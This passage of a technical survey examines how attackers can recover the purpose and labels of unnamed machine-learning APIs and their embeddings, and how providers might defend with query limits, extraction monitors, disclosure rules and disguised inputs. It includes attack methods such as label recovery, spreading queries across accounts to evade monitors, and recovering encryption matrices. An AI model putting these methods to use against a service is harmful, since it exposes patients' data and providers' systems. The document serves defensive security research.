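Oikarinen and Weng tested this on a standard ImageNet classifier, with the method choosing from the 1,000 true class names. It named 95.0% of the outputs correctly using ImageNet pictures as probes, and 46.2% using CIFAR-100 pictures. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. Gaps in the attacker's image collection are therefore less of an obstacle here than they were for the ImageNet search.

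How accurately the outputs can be named also depends on the list of candidate words. When Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 common English words as candidates instead of the class names, the average similarity between the chosen word and the true name fell from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 means identical. An attacker who first found the domain could write a much shorter list, which would make the outputs easier to name.

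CLIP also has to be able to distinguish the classes. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may not work on highly specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images. Similarly, CLIP might recognise a skin lesion but not distinguish a dermatofibroma from a mole. A face recogniser's labels are people's names, and an attacker would normally need a named photograph of a person to recover their label.

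### Searching a collection of models for a concept

*Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) introduces *ProbeLog*, a method for model search. When a user types "dog", for example, ProbeLog searches a collection of unlabelled models for an output that recognises dogs.

Kahana and colleagues send the same 4,000 pictures from the COCO dataset to every model. Each output's descriptor is the ordered list of its raw scores on those pictures. To make a comparable descriptor for the word "dog", they use CLIP to score how well the word fits each picture.

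The two lists are on different scales, so Kahana and colleagues subtract each list's average and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose there were only three probes, showing a dog, a bus and a beach. An output might give them raw scores of 6, −2 and 1, while CLIP scores the word "dog" against them at 0.28, 0.16 and 0.20. After rescaling, the first list becomes 1.3, −1.1 and −0.2, and the second becomes 1.3, −1.1 and −0.3, so the output is a good match for "dog".

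The method then compares the lists only on the pictures with the highest scores in the query, here the ones CLIP rates most dog-like. Kahana and colleagues suggest that a model's scores are reliable only for pictures where its confidence is high. When they compared the lists on all 4,000 pictures instead, accuracy in one test fell from 43.8% to 16.9%.

The search was tested on two collections of models. The first contains 1,500 models trained for the test, each on 15 to 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with more than 85,000 outputs in total. The second contains 71 real classifiers from Hugging Face, with about 400 outputs. A search could start from a word or from an output of another model.

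| Search | Best match correct | Correct match in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| From a word to the ImageNet models | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| From a word to the Hugging Face models | 34.0% | 53.7% |
| From a Hugging Face output to the ImageNet models | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| From an ImageNet output to the Hugging Face models | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| From one ImageNet model's output to the others | 72.8% | 92.6% |

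Guessing at random among 1,000 ImageNet classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so 43.8% is a strong result. The comparison with chance is less clear for the Hugging Face models, which cover fewer concepts. For those models, Kahana and colleagues also decided by hand which labels counted as matches, and they accepted a general term for a specific one, such as "cat" for "Siamese cat".

An attacker facing an unnamed API must instead start with an output and find the word for it. In the first search, each concept had about 85 correct outputs on average, and finding any one of them counted as a success. The third row of the table is closer to the attacker's situation. The researchers took an output from a real model and looked for the most similar output among models whose labels they knew. The best match was right 40.6% of the time. An attacker would need a library of labelled models to do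 this.

The choice of probes made a large difference here too. In the same test, accuracy rose to 57.8% with ImageNet pictures and 51.4% with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from object names, but fell to 1.3% with simple computer-drawn patterns. Kahana and colleagues note that COCO doesn't include medical subjects, so their standard probes would probably reveal little about the hospital's model. An attacker who already suspected the model was trained on skin lesions could use pictures of skin instead.

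*ProbeLog* needs few queries. The 4,000 pictures produce descriptors for every output at once, whereas ADI's search for related concepts took at least 40,000 queries. However, it reads raw scores, which many APIs do not return. A confidence vector contains some of the same information. If z<sub>i</sub> is the raw score for output i and p<sub>i</sub> is its probability, then:

ln p<sub>i</sub> = z<sub>i</sub> − c

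The number c is the same for every output on a given picture but changes from picture to picture. An attacker could remove it by subtracting the average of ln p over all the outputs, which would leave each raw score relative to the average for that picture. Kahana and colleagues didn't test whether the search works with these adjusted scores. The attack would be harder if the service rounded its answers, because many probabilities would become 0.00, which has no logarithm.

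### Describing an output from its probability alone

A more recent method, from *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses the probabilities directly. It starts with the description "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws a picture from the description, and the classifier returns a probability for the output under investigation. Depending on whether that probability has risen or fallen, one language model suggests a change to the description and a second makes it. The process stops when the classifier chooses the output under investigation for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. It then lists the five words that activate the output most strongly.

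Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes. The average similarity between the five words and the true class name was 0.64 for one network and 0.49 for another, compared with 0.03 for random words. These scores measure similarity in meaning, not the percentage of classes identified correctly. A description can also capture the surroundings instead of the object. In their example, huskies, snow or people in winter clothing might also trigger a "dog sled" output.

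Each step took about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics processors, so one output could take up to four hours. All seven of the hospital's outputs would take at most 29 hours, which would be feasible for a determined attacker. The method also depends on very small changes, since it counts any rise in probability of more than 0.0001 as progress. A service that returned only two decimal places would hide most of the early progress.

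### Recovering the labels of text classifiers

*Label Forensics* works with even less information, since the text classifier returns only a label number, such as 0 or 1.

To collect examples, the investigator goes through the WordNet dictionary from general words to specific ones, and a language model writes a sentence for each word. The classifier then assigns each sentence to one of the labels. If a label gets too few sentences, the investigator adds paraphrases, sentences about related words, and examples from a collection of harmful text.

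The investigator next looks for the most typical sentences for each label. An encoder turns a sentence into numbers, the investigator adds random noise to them, and a decoder turns the result back into a slightly different sentence. The investigator looks for the largest amount of noise at which enough of the new sentences, say 70%, keep the original label. A sentence that can change a lot without changing its label is probably typical of that label. The method also favours sentences close to the average for their own label and far from the averages for the others.

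Finally, a language model suggests short descriptions of the selected sentences. A second model counts how many of the sentences imply each description, and the investigator keeps the descriptions with the highest counts.

The researchers tested the method on five public classifiers. They generated 100 new sentences for each label and measured label consistency, the share of sentences that the classifier gave the intended label. Label consistency averaged about 92%.

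| Classifier | Average label consistency | One of its labels | Recovered description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 91.1% | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Sentiment | 86.6% | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Spam | 96.0% | Legitimate message | brightness, cleanliness |
| Jailbreak detection | 92.0% | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | 95.5% | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a language model to break its safety rules.)

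Label consistency shows that the investigator can write more sentences that get the same label, not that the description is right. High consistency is also partly built into the method, which selects sentences for their stability. A spam filter that let almost everything through would give nearly 100% consistency for its "legitimate" label, whatever the sentences were about. The jailbreak detector's label for harmless prompts reached 100%, but the recovered description was "brightness, relaxation", from which nobody could guess that the model screens prompts.

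The descriptions were good for the emotion classifier, whose labels are ordinary words for what a sentence expresses. They were much worse for the spam and jailbreak classifiers, whose labels depend on what the sender is trying to do. Many commercially sensitive classifiers are probably more like the spam and jailbreak classifiers, since they predict things such as fraud or the risk that a customer will leave.

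The researchers also tried the method on a Hugging Face classifier with two labels and no documentation. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical, such as a complaint about a company's nasty new policy, and those with label 1 were mostly favourable. The researchers concluded that the model detects sentiment. They also compared its sentences with those from the five known classifiers. Label 0 was most similar to "very negative", at 0.36, but the spam filter's label for legitimate messages scored nearly as high, at 0.31. The sentences are better evidence than these scores, but the researchers could not check their conclusion without documentation.

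Even if the outputs do represent sentiment, an attacker who wanted auxiliary data would still have to find out whether the model was trained on film reviews, tweets or patients' comments about a clinic. In the pneumonia example, by contrast, the search found the kind of data but not the meaning of the outputs.

### Translating unlabelled embeddings

Instead of classes, a text embedding model returns an embedding, a long list of numbers, often 768. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so companies store them in databases to let software search documents by meaning. The individual numbers have no names to remove, and different models produce incompatible embeddings, so a stolen database might look harmless.

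*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to read such a database without access to the model that made it. The attacker knows that the hidden documents are text and which language they are in. The attacker can also freely use a different embedding model, but has no passage embedded by both models.

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, relies on similarities between passages. Two messages about invoices should be close together in any good model, and both should be far from a message about football. The method trains a network to translate the unknown model's embeddings into the known model's. As in a GAN, discriminators check whether the translations look real. Translating an embedding there and back must also return something close to the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages. When they removed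 any one of these parts in a test on one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

The main tests used a collection of search questions with answers from Wikipedia. The translator received a million embedded passages from each model, then had to match new passages to the right embedding out of 8,192. It succeeded for 82% to 100% of them, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because models built on the same base network often matched without any translation.

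Medical records were harder to match. For models with different base networks, the translator found the right record between 1% and 60% of the time. Jha and colleagues also tried to infer patients' diseases by comparing each translated record with 2,673 descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% when they used the original embeddings with the model that produced them. The translations therefore leaked some medical information, but much less than the originals would have.

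Researchers also tried to reconstruct the text of 50 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were far from exact copies, but they could include names, dates and financial details.

However, before applying their translator to medical records, Jha and colleagues trained it using a million of the unknown model's embeddings of general-knowledge text. A thief with a stolen medical database would have only medical embeddings from that model, and would have to guess what sort of text to compare them with. The experiments don't show how well the method would work in that case. Hiding the subject of the documents might help somewhat, since the thief would be less likely to choose suitable text.

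The size of the database also matters. For one pair of models, the translator's accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), needs less data. It sorts the embeddings from each model into about 20 clusters, then matches the two sets of clusters by their similarities to one another. The matched clusters give a first estimate of how to rotate one set of embeddings onto the other, which the method then refines. With about 26,000 passages from each model, it matched 96% to 100% of new passages correctly. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. Dar also drew both sets of passages from the same collection, so we don't yet know how well the method works on mismatched text.

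*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how an attacker can identify a search service's hidden embedding model from the documents the service returns, so an attacker who can query the service may not need to translate anything. The attacker runs the same queries through several well-known embedding models and rules out any that return different documents. Commands such as "Short answer only" and strings of random letters can be useful queries, because different models match them to different documents. The attack works only if the documents are public and the hidden model is among those tested. If it succeeds, the attacker can use existing methods to reconstruct text from the model's embeddings.

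All these embedding attacks target the stored or submitted text, not the examples used to train the embedding model. They would threaten a classifier's training data only if the owner had stored that data as embeddings and the database leaked.

### Unnamed columns in tables

No published test seems to have recovered the meaning of unnamed columns from a model's answers alone. This gap matters because banks, insurers and hospitals often train models on tables.

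The nearest evidence comes from research on finding and comparing tables. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) tests the effect of replacing column names with position numbers. A method that relied on the names did much worse, and one of its scores fell from 0.58 to 0.29. For three methods that didn't use the names, the same score changed by no more than 0.02. So a table's contents can be informative without its headings. But these methods could see the values in the table, which an attacker with access only to an unlabelled API cannot.

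Such an attacker could still try to guess what each input means by varying its value. If the model's output changed sharply when the fourth input went from 17 to 18, for example, that input might be an age. Limits on the accepted values would also give clues, since an input that takes only whole numbers from 1 to 12 could well be a month. Inputs without such distinctive values would be harder to guess.

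## Can a deployed service keep its domain secret?

The attacks described so far use only the model's answers, because the researchers excluded other sources of information. Someone attacking a real service can use those sources too, and may learn what the model does before sending it any pictures.

### How the domain gets out without an attack on the model

A diagnosis model can only be used if quite a few people know what it does. Whoever takes the photograph has to know that it should show one lesion through a dermatoscope. The doctor has to know the model's diagnosis and how often that diagnosis is wrong. The developers who connected the model to the patient records needed the table that translates outputs into diagnoses, and the staff who retrain the model need the images. If the hospital sells the service to other clinics, the doctors and developers at each clinic will also have to know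 what the model does.

The hospital can therefore hide the domain only from outsiders, and even they may discover it without much difficulty. The service's web address or login page may name the dermatology department. An attacker who gets a copy of the doctors' app can read its menus and possibly extract the table of diagnoses. An error message such as "no lesion found" reveals the domain. A job advertisement, a conference talk or a former employee might also reveal it.

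The input format also gives clues. A model that accepts greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and returns ten numbers probably reads handwritten digits, because that is the format of MNIST. Preparation steps can reveal more. If the calling software digitally removes hairs from each image before sending it, the images probably show skin.

A provider could close some of these gaps with a neutral address, numbered error codes and a server that prepares the images itself. The domain is easiest to hide when only other programs use the model. In a bank's payment system, a fraud model might receive 40 numbers from one program and return a score to another, and only a few engineers would need to know what it was for. But an intruder who reached the model through the bank's network could probably also read the program that calls it and learn the model's purpose.

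Removing domain metadata hardly applies to a language model that answers in words, because the provider cannot remove the words without removing the answer. An attacker who found an unnamed chatbot could ask it what it was for. If it refused to answer, the attacker could ask about melanomas and mortgages and see which answers were better. A general-purpose language model also has no narrow domain to hide. However, a provider could offer a text classifier that returns only "0" or "1" as an unnamed API, just as it could an image classifier.

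### What query limits buy

If the provider has prevented all these leaks, the attacker has to query the model, and the provider can limit how fast each account sends queries. The table shows how long several attacks would take from one account under two limits. A clinic that photographs 100 lesions a day could work comfortably within the stricter limit.

| Attack | Queries | At one query a second | At 500 queries a day |
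|---|---|---|---|
| Matching seven outputs to diagnoses with labelled photographs | 140 | 2 minutes | Less than a day |
| Describing every output with ProbeLog's standard pictures | 4,000 | 67 minutes | 8 days |
| Finding the domain with ADI | 50,000 | 14 hours | 100 days |
| Finding the domain with GDI | 12 million | 139 days | 66 years |
| Copying a CIFAR-10 model without any data | 20 million | 231 days | 110 years |

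A limit of one query per second would stop GDI for most purposes if it really needs 12 million queries. On the lowest estimate, about 245,000, GDI would finish in three days. ADI would finish overnight. A daily quota works much better because it can match what a clinic needs in a day. A per-second limit has to allow for busy moments, so an attacker can use the spare capacity all night.

These query limits help keep the domain secret, but neither does much to protect patients once the attacker knows it. Membership inference may need only one query to the hospital's model for each photograph, because the shadow models run on the attacker's own computer.

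Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, an average of about 670 per account, and trained their own models on the answers. With 100 accounts, an attacker could send ADI's 50,000 queries in one day without exceeding the quota of 500 per account. But anyone can sign up for a chatbot, while an attacker would have to steal each login to the hospital's service. For a private API, controlling who gets an account may matter more than limiting what each account can do.

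### Can the provider notice the search?

Recent work on detecting suspicious queries concerns language models, where the usual worry is that someone is copying the model. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look at 1,500 queries at a time and ask whether they differ as a group from past traffic. They turn each query into an embedding and calculate:

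MMD² = a + b − 2c

Here, a is the average similarity between pairs of past queries, b is the same for pairs of new queries, and c is the average similarity between a past query and a new one. If all three are 0.6, the result is zero. If only c falls to 0.4, the result is 0.4, because the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

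This method caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 94% of batches when attack queries were 10% of the traffic and 59% when they were 5%. An adapted version of PRADA, a detector from 2019, caught 78% of the all-attack batches and 19% of the batches with 5% attack queries, and it raised false alarms on 7.3% of ordinary batches.

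These tests drew the ordinary batches and the past traffic from the same datasets, so ordinary use never changed over time. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried the same statistic on real chatbot traffic. The threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6% of weeks. The statistic caught 60% of campaigns that used a set of maths questions, 27% of those that used real users' prompts on a narrow topic, and almost none of those that used real prompts chosen at random.

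Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries drift in the same direction. The simulated attacker had 50 accounts, each sending no more queries than a typical user. Monitors that checked accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. The group monitor caught campaigns with no ordinary prompts mixed in during 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. When the attacker mixed in ordinary prompts, the best version caught 50% to 96%. However, the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in each of these tests. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector was reliable without frequent false alarms.

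Attacks are hard to detect because ordinary users also act in groups, for instance when a whole class has the same homework. If some group of real users behaves exactly as an attacker would in one week out of 20, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of such attacks, whatever its design. Khilar also found that customers testing a model on a standard set of questions set off the alarm about as often as attackers did.

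The hospital should find it easier than a chatbot operator to notice a search for the domain, because people ask chatbots about everything, while clinics send the lesion model almost nothing except pictures of skin. ADI starts with images from its pool, such as digits, shirts and faces, and a simple check on each image would probably flag most of them. This is a fairly safe guess, but neither study tested an image classifier.

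When the service detects pictures that do not show skin, it should return answers as usual and alert the hospital's security staff. If it rejected those pictures, an attacker could find the domain by seeing which pictures it accepted, which would be quicker than measuring the model's confidence.

Monitoring is much weaker against an attacker who has already guessed the domain, for example from the login page. That attacker would never send the pictures that monitoring would flag as suspicious. They would still need to send 140 lesion photographs to identify the outputs, but these would look like normal traffic from a busy clinic.

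### Returning only the winning class

The provider can also return only the predicted class, such as "class 6", without probabilities. GDI and ADI would then not work as published, because both rely on probabilities. But this restriction does not keep the domain secret, because the ImageNet search and *Domain Bridge* found domains using only the predicted class.

Returning only labels, without probabilities, seems to reduce what an attacker can do afterwards. Huang and colleagues' membership attack on face models did worse without the probabilities. Copying a model without real data was also much less successful with labels alone. But BREP-MI reconstructed faces from labels almost as well as KED-MI did with access to the weights.

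Returning only labels makes the service less useful to doctors. A lesion that scores 0.51 for mole and 0.45 for melanoma needs a biopsy, and one that scores 0.97 for mole probably doesn't, but a label-only service would return "mole" for both. Zhao and colleagues note that defending against copying while maintaining good performance is hardest in high-stakes uses with strict accuracy requirements. A hospital might reasonably show its own doctors the probabilities and return only labels to outside callers.

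### Many models already lack documentation

Many models have no useful description even though nobody is trying to hide them. Kahana and colleagues examined the model cards (documentation pages) of 1.2 million models on Hugging Face. Over 30% of the models had no card, and another 28.9% had a blank card or an unfilled template. The remaining 40% or so had some text, but the researchers could not tell how many described the training data.

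*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier survey by Liang and colleagues, which found that 44.2% of Hugging Face models had a model card. More models now have one, but many of the cards are empty.

A provider will find it hard to rely on secrecy because researchers have good reasons to build and publish tools that recover the missing information. People who want to use these models need to know what they do. ProbeLog and the ImageNet search both came from this sort of work. An attacker can use the same tools, which are likely to improve even if no one is interested in attacking unnamed APIs.

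### What the law requires providers to disclose

The law may also require a provider to say what a model is for. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act, which became law in 2024, and in older legislation on medical devices. The table shows these rules as of December 2026.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and sorting job applications | Organisations that use the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
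| AI Act instructions for high-risk AI in regulated products, including most medical AI | Organisations that use the system | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Summary of training content for general-purpose models | The public | In force; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Instructions for medical devices | Users, and the public if the manufacturer has a website | In force |

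The instructions for high-risk systems would restore most of the domain metadata. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires them to state the provider's identity, the system's intended purpose and its accuracy. Where relevant, they must also describe the input data and explain how to interpret the output. The provider must give the instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system, but need not publish them. The article does not require the API to return label names, so the hospital could send its client clinics a manual and leave the outputs unnamed.

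The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of the standards as published. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

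The Act will also make some of this public, because providers of most systems in the first row of the table will have to register them in an open EU database and state their intended purpose. Credit-scoring and similar models are otherwise among the best candidates for an unnamed API, since programs can use their output without a person reading it.

Medical software comes under both sets of rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical AI counts as high-risk because the device rules already require an outside body to assess it. Those rules also require manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose and to publish this information on their website if they have one. Anyone can therefore look up what a commercial lesion classifier does. A company selling one could at most hide which of its products a particular API belongs to. Hospitals that build software only for their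 own patients have lighter duties.

Of these duties, only the training-content summary is specifically about disclosing training data to the public. It applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and not to a lesion classifier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must list all large public datasets used and the most heavily scraped web domains, but allows less detail where trade secrets are at stake. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider, but the AI Office could not yet issue fines then.

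### What auditors and affected people lose

Documentation helps people find out whether a model is treating them fairly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of someone turned down for a job or a public benefit, who may be unable to tell whether an AI system put them at an unfair disadvantage. Finding out is even harder if nobody will say what the model was predicting. A patient who doesn't know that a lesion model exists can't ask whether it was trained on their photographs.

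Auditors cannot measure how often a model is wrong without knowing what the right answers are. Without the domain, they also would not know where to look for weaknesses. An auditor who knew that the model was trained on HAM10000, whose images came from clinics in Vienna and Queensland, would want to check how well it works on darker skin. An auditor who had only the unnamed API would first have to recover the labels, with the same tools as an attacker and the same risk of getting them wrong.

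The hospital can avoid much of this harm by keeping full documentation and giving it to auditors in confidence. The EU's 2026 regulation already has a similar arrangement, in which public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through market surveillance authorities. Patients, journalists and independent researchers have no such access, and the hospital cannot publish the information for them without also giving it to attackers.

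## Does disguising the inputs hide the domain better?

An attacker can find an unnamed model's domain because the model responds to ordinary pictures. A provider could prevent this by scrambling every training image with a secret transformation. The model would then produce meaningful outputs only for images scrambled in the same way, and its output for an ordinary photograph of a lesion would be much like its output for one of a lorry.

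Sharma and Chen (2019), in *Disguised-Nets*, proposed disguising the inputs when people rent cloud computers to train models on private images. The owner transforms all the images with one secret key, replaces the class names with numbers, and uploads only the results. The cloud company can then train a standard network on them. Sharma and Chen wanted to stop an early form of domain inference, in which an attacker sends many pictures of one kind, such as photographs of one person, and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer.

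The later searches also look for pictures that get confident or consistent answers from the model. Disguised training images don't look like anything in a public collection, so no dataset should stand out. Model inversion should become less useful, because even a perfect reconstruction would be a scrambled image that the attacker couldn't read without the key.

### Who has to hold the key

Doctors take ordinary photographs, so software has to disguise each one before it reaches the model. If the hospital's server does this for every caller, an intruder with a stolen login can send ordinary pictures and search for the domain as before. The disguise would then help only against someone who stole the model file but not the server's software.

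To stop the intruder as well, the hospital would have to put the key in the software at each clinic. Someone who found the API but lacked that software could not query it usefully. But every clinic would then hold the key, and anyone who obtained the software could disguise pictures they chose, which makes most keys much easier to work out.

A random key is still a better secret than a domain. *Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that even the weakest attacker it considers knows the domain and the disguising method, and lacks only the key.

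### Three ways to disguise an image

Yangsibo Huang, Zhao Song, Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora introduced InstaHide in 2020. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that InstaHide blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights that add up to one, then flips the sign of each pixel at random. If it blends four images equally and their values at one pixel are 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, and a coin toss decides whether the result is 0.4 or −0.4. InstaHide blends the private images' labels with the same weights. It encodes every private image many times and makes new random choices each time, so it has no fixed key.

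Randomised multidimensional transformation (RMT) is one of the methods in the Disguised-Nets family. It divides each image into blocks and multiplies the block at each position by a secret matrix:

G(X<sub>j</sub>) = R<sub>j</sub>(X<sub>j</sub> + Δ<sub>j</sub>)

Here X<sub>j</sub> is the block at position j, R<sub>j</sub> is the secret matrix for that position, and Δ<sub>j</sub> is optional noise. Every image uses the same set of matrices, so similar images stay similar after the disguise and a network can still learn to classify them. The table shows one block of four pixels, without noise.

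| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Original block X | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Secret matrix R | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Disguised block RX | 4, 3 | 5, 4 |

The top-left number, for example, is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The matrix is invertible, so anyone who knows it can undo the multiplication exactly. Rojas and colleagues use orthogonal matrices, which are invertible and rotate or reflect the data without stretching it.

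*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh et al., 2021) is a scheme for hospitals to publish X-rays in encoded form so that anyone can train a model on them. The hospital cuts each image into patches and passes each one through a small network with random, secret weights. It then adds numbers that mark the patch's position, applies one more random layer, and shuffles the patches. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 lists of 2,048 numbers. Unlike RMT, NeuraCrypt changes the format of the image, so an attacker who found an API for NeuraCrypt codes would see at once that it did not accept pictures.

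### Tests against domain inference

Gu and Chen tested InstaHide and RMT against GDI, their attack that ranks whole datasets. They used a mild version of InstaHide that mixed each training image with only one other, and a version of RMT with four blocks and no noise. Both disguises made GDI much worse at choosing the most similar dataset, and GDI's results varied widely between runs. The disguises also lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 points.

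In 2023, Gu and Chen tested RMT and NeuraCrypt against ADI, which searches for individual classes. They left out InstaHide because they now considered it too weak. Model inversion worked much less well with the pictures ADI found for models with disguised inputs than with those it found for ordinary models. Disguising the inputs again lowered accuracy by up to 7 points.

The attackers in these tests searched with ordinary pictures and did not adapt to the encoding. Gu and Chen justify this by saying that the encoding is secret. That is reasonable for RMT and NeuraCrypt, but InstaHide has no secret key. An attacker who knew that the hospital used InstaHide could blend and flip the pictures in the dataset pool in the same way, then search with those.

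Adapting to RMT would be harder. An attacker could try adjusting the matrices until the model gave consistent answers to pictures from one candidate domain. The four matrices in the GDI test contain only 1,024 numbers in total, far fewer than the weights in a typical image classifier. But adjusting that many numbers might also let the attacker make a wrong domain seem to fit. Gu and Chen did not test this kind of attack.

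Disguising the inputs may reduce accuracy more for medical images. Rojas and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,820 microscope images of breast tissue and measured F1, a score out of 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Standard image classifiers scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the original images. RMT lowered these scores by about 10%, and NeuraCrypt did worse than RMT.

RMT cut the overlap between the model's polyp outlines and the correct ones from about 0.92 to 0.48 in images from inside the bowel. Rojas and colleagues conclude that disguising inputs is practical for classification but not for tasks that depend on exact position. Even for classification, a hospital might not accept a 10% loss to hide what its model is for.

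### How outsiders broke InstaHide

None of these schemes has been shown to withstand attack by independent researchers. Outsiders broke InstaHide completely and NeuraCrypt under some conditions. The tests of RMT described here all come from groups that include its developers.

Carlini and colleagues attacked InstaHide by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips. In the example above, both 0.4 and −0.4 become 0.4. They then trained a network that could detect with 91% accuracy whether two encoded images shared a private source, and used its results to group the encodings. They recovered most of the weights from the blended labels. With these, they could write each group as a set of equations and solve for the original image, treating the public images as random noise.

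InstaHide's developers published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Carlini and colleagues recovered recognisable copies of all 100 in under an hour. They didn't know what kind of pictures the challenge contained, and they trained their network on ordinary public images. So InstaHide failed to protect either the private images or their domain.

Blending in more images would not have helped, because more public images average out to smoother noise. Encoding each image only once also failed to stop the researchers, although their second attack required the full set of public images and a GAN trained on pictures similar to the private ones. In a test with one private and three public images per blend, this attack identified all three public images 69% of the time. Subtracting them left a near-perfect copy of the private image.

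Both attacks start from encoded training images. A cloud company that trained the hospital's model would have these images, but an intruder who can only query the model would not.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that any useful encoding must leak some information about its input. If a network can learn to detect melanoma from encoded photographs, each encoding must carry some information about whether the photograph shows one. If the same encodings also let networks learn many unrelated facts, such as the patient's sex or the lesion's position, an attacker can combine those facts to tell which of two photographs produced a given encoding.

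This proof did not cover encodings with a secret key. In a later paper on NeuraCrypt, several of the same researchers note that the result extends to keyed encodings if the attacker can have other images encoded on request, as someone with a clinic's software could. Telling two known photographs apart also reveals much less than reconstructing one.

### NeuraCrypt and the argument over threat models

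That later paper, *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021), describes an attack on a challenge that NeuraCrypt's developers had set. The attackers received a set of chest X-rays and the encoded versions in a different order, and had to match each X-ray to its encoded version without the key.

The attackers made many random encoders of their own and trained a network to judge whether a patch and a code belonged together, which it did only moderately better than chance. Combining these judgements over whole images matched about 2% of the X-rays correctly. The numbers that mark each patch's position also left traces in the codes, and using these to undo the shuffling raised the figure to about 50%. The attackers then trained a copy of the secret encoder on the tentative matches, including the wrong ones, and used it to correct the errors. They matched all 14,643 of the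 challenge's X-rays correctly, in under six hours on one computer.

For domain inference, the copied encoder matters more than the matches. An attacker who had it could encode a pool of ordinary datasets and search them with ADI as if the model took undisguised inputs. Carlini and colleagues calculate that about 60 images with their encodings would contain enough information to determine the encoder.

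Yala and colleagues had already reported that NeuraCrypt could not resist an attacker who had such pairs. In a reply printed in the paper, they argue that the challenge was only a simplified exercise, since someone who has all the original X-rays has no reason to attack the encoded ones. They say a realistic attacker would have the encoded X-rays and public X-rays from other hospitals. Their second challenge, which covered that case, remained unsolved.

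Carlini and colleagues accept that their attack does not work from encoded images alone, but they argue that cryptographers expect a cipher to stay secure even when the attacker knows some of the original messages, because small weaknesses tend to lead to complete breaks. They add that an attacker could easily get known images by visiting the hospital for a scan and asking for a copy. A hospital also cannot take back data it has published, so an attack discovered ten years later would still expose its patients.

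Which side is right depends on whom the hospital wants to keep out. An outsider who finds an unnamed API has no originals and no encodings, and knows less than the attacker in the unsolved challenge, who knows that the images are X-rays. An employee at a client clinic can see both the photographs and what the software sends, so the 2021 attack is a reasonable concern there, but that employee already knows the domain.

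Gu and Chen describe RMT and NeuraCrypt as provably secure against an attacker who has only the disguised images and the model. That claim seems too strong for NeuraCrypt, because Yala and colleagues say in their reply that their theory shows only that an ideal encoding exists and does not extend to the network they built.

### Recovering RMT's matrices

RMT without noise should be even easier to break with known pairs. Suppose an attacker learns that the block 2, 1, 1, 1 in the earlier example became 4, 3, 5, 4. If the top row of the secret matrix is a, b, the disguised top row gives two equations:

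2a + b = 4 and a + b = 3

So a is 1 and b is 2. The bottom row of the disguised block gives 1 and 3 in the same way, which completes the matrix. One pair of images could reveal the matrix at every position, except where the original block was too plain, such as solid black. If the provider adds noise, the attacker needs more pairs and uses linear regression to find the best-fitting matrix.

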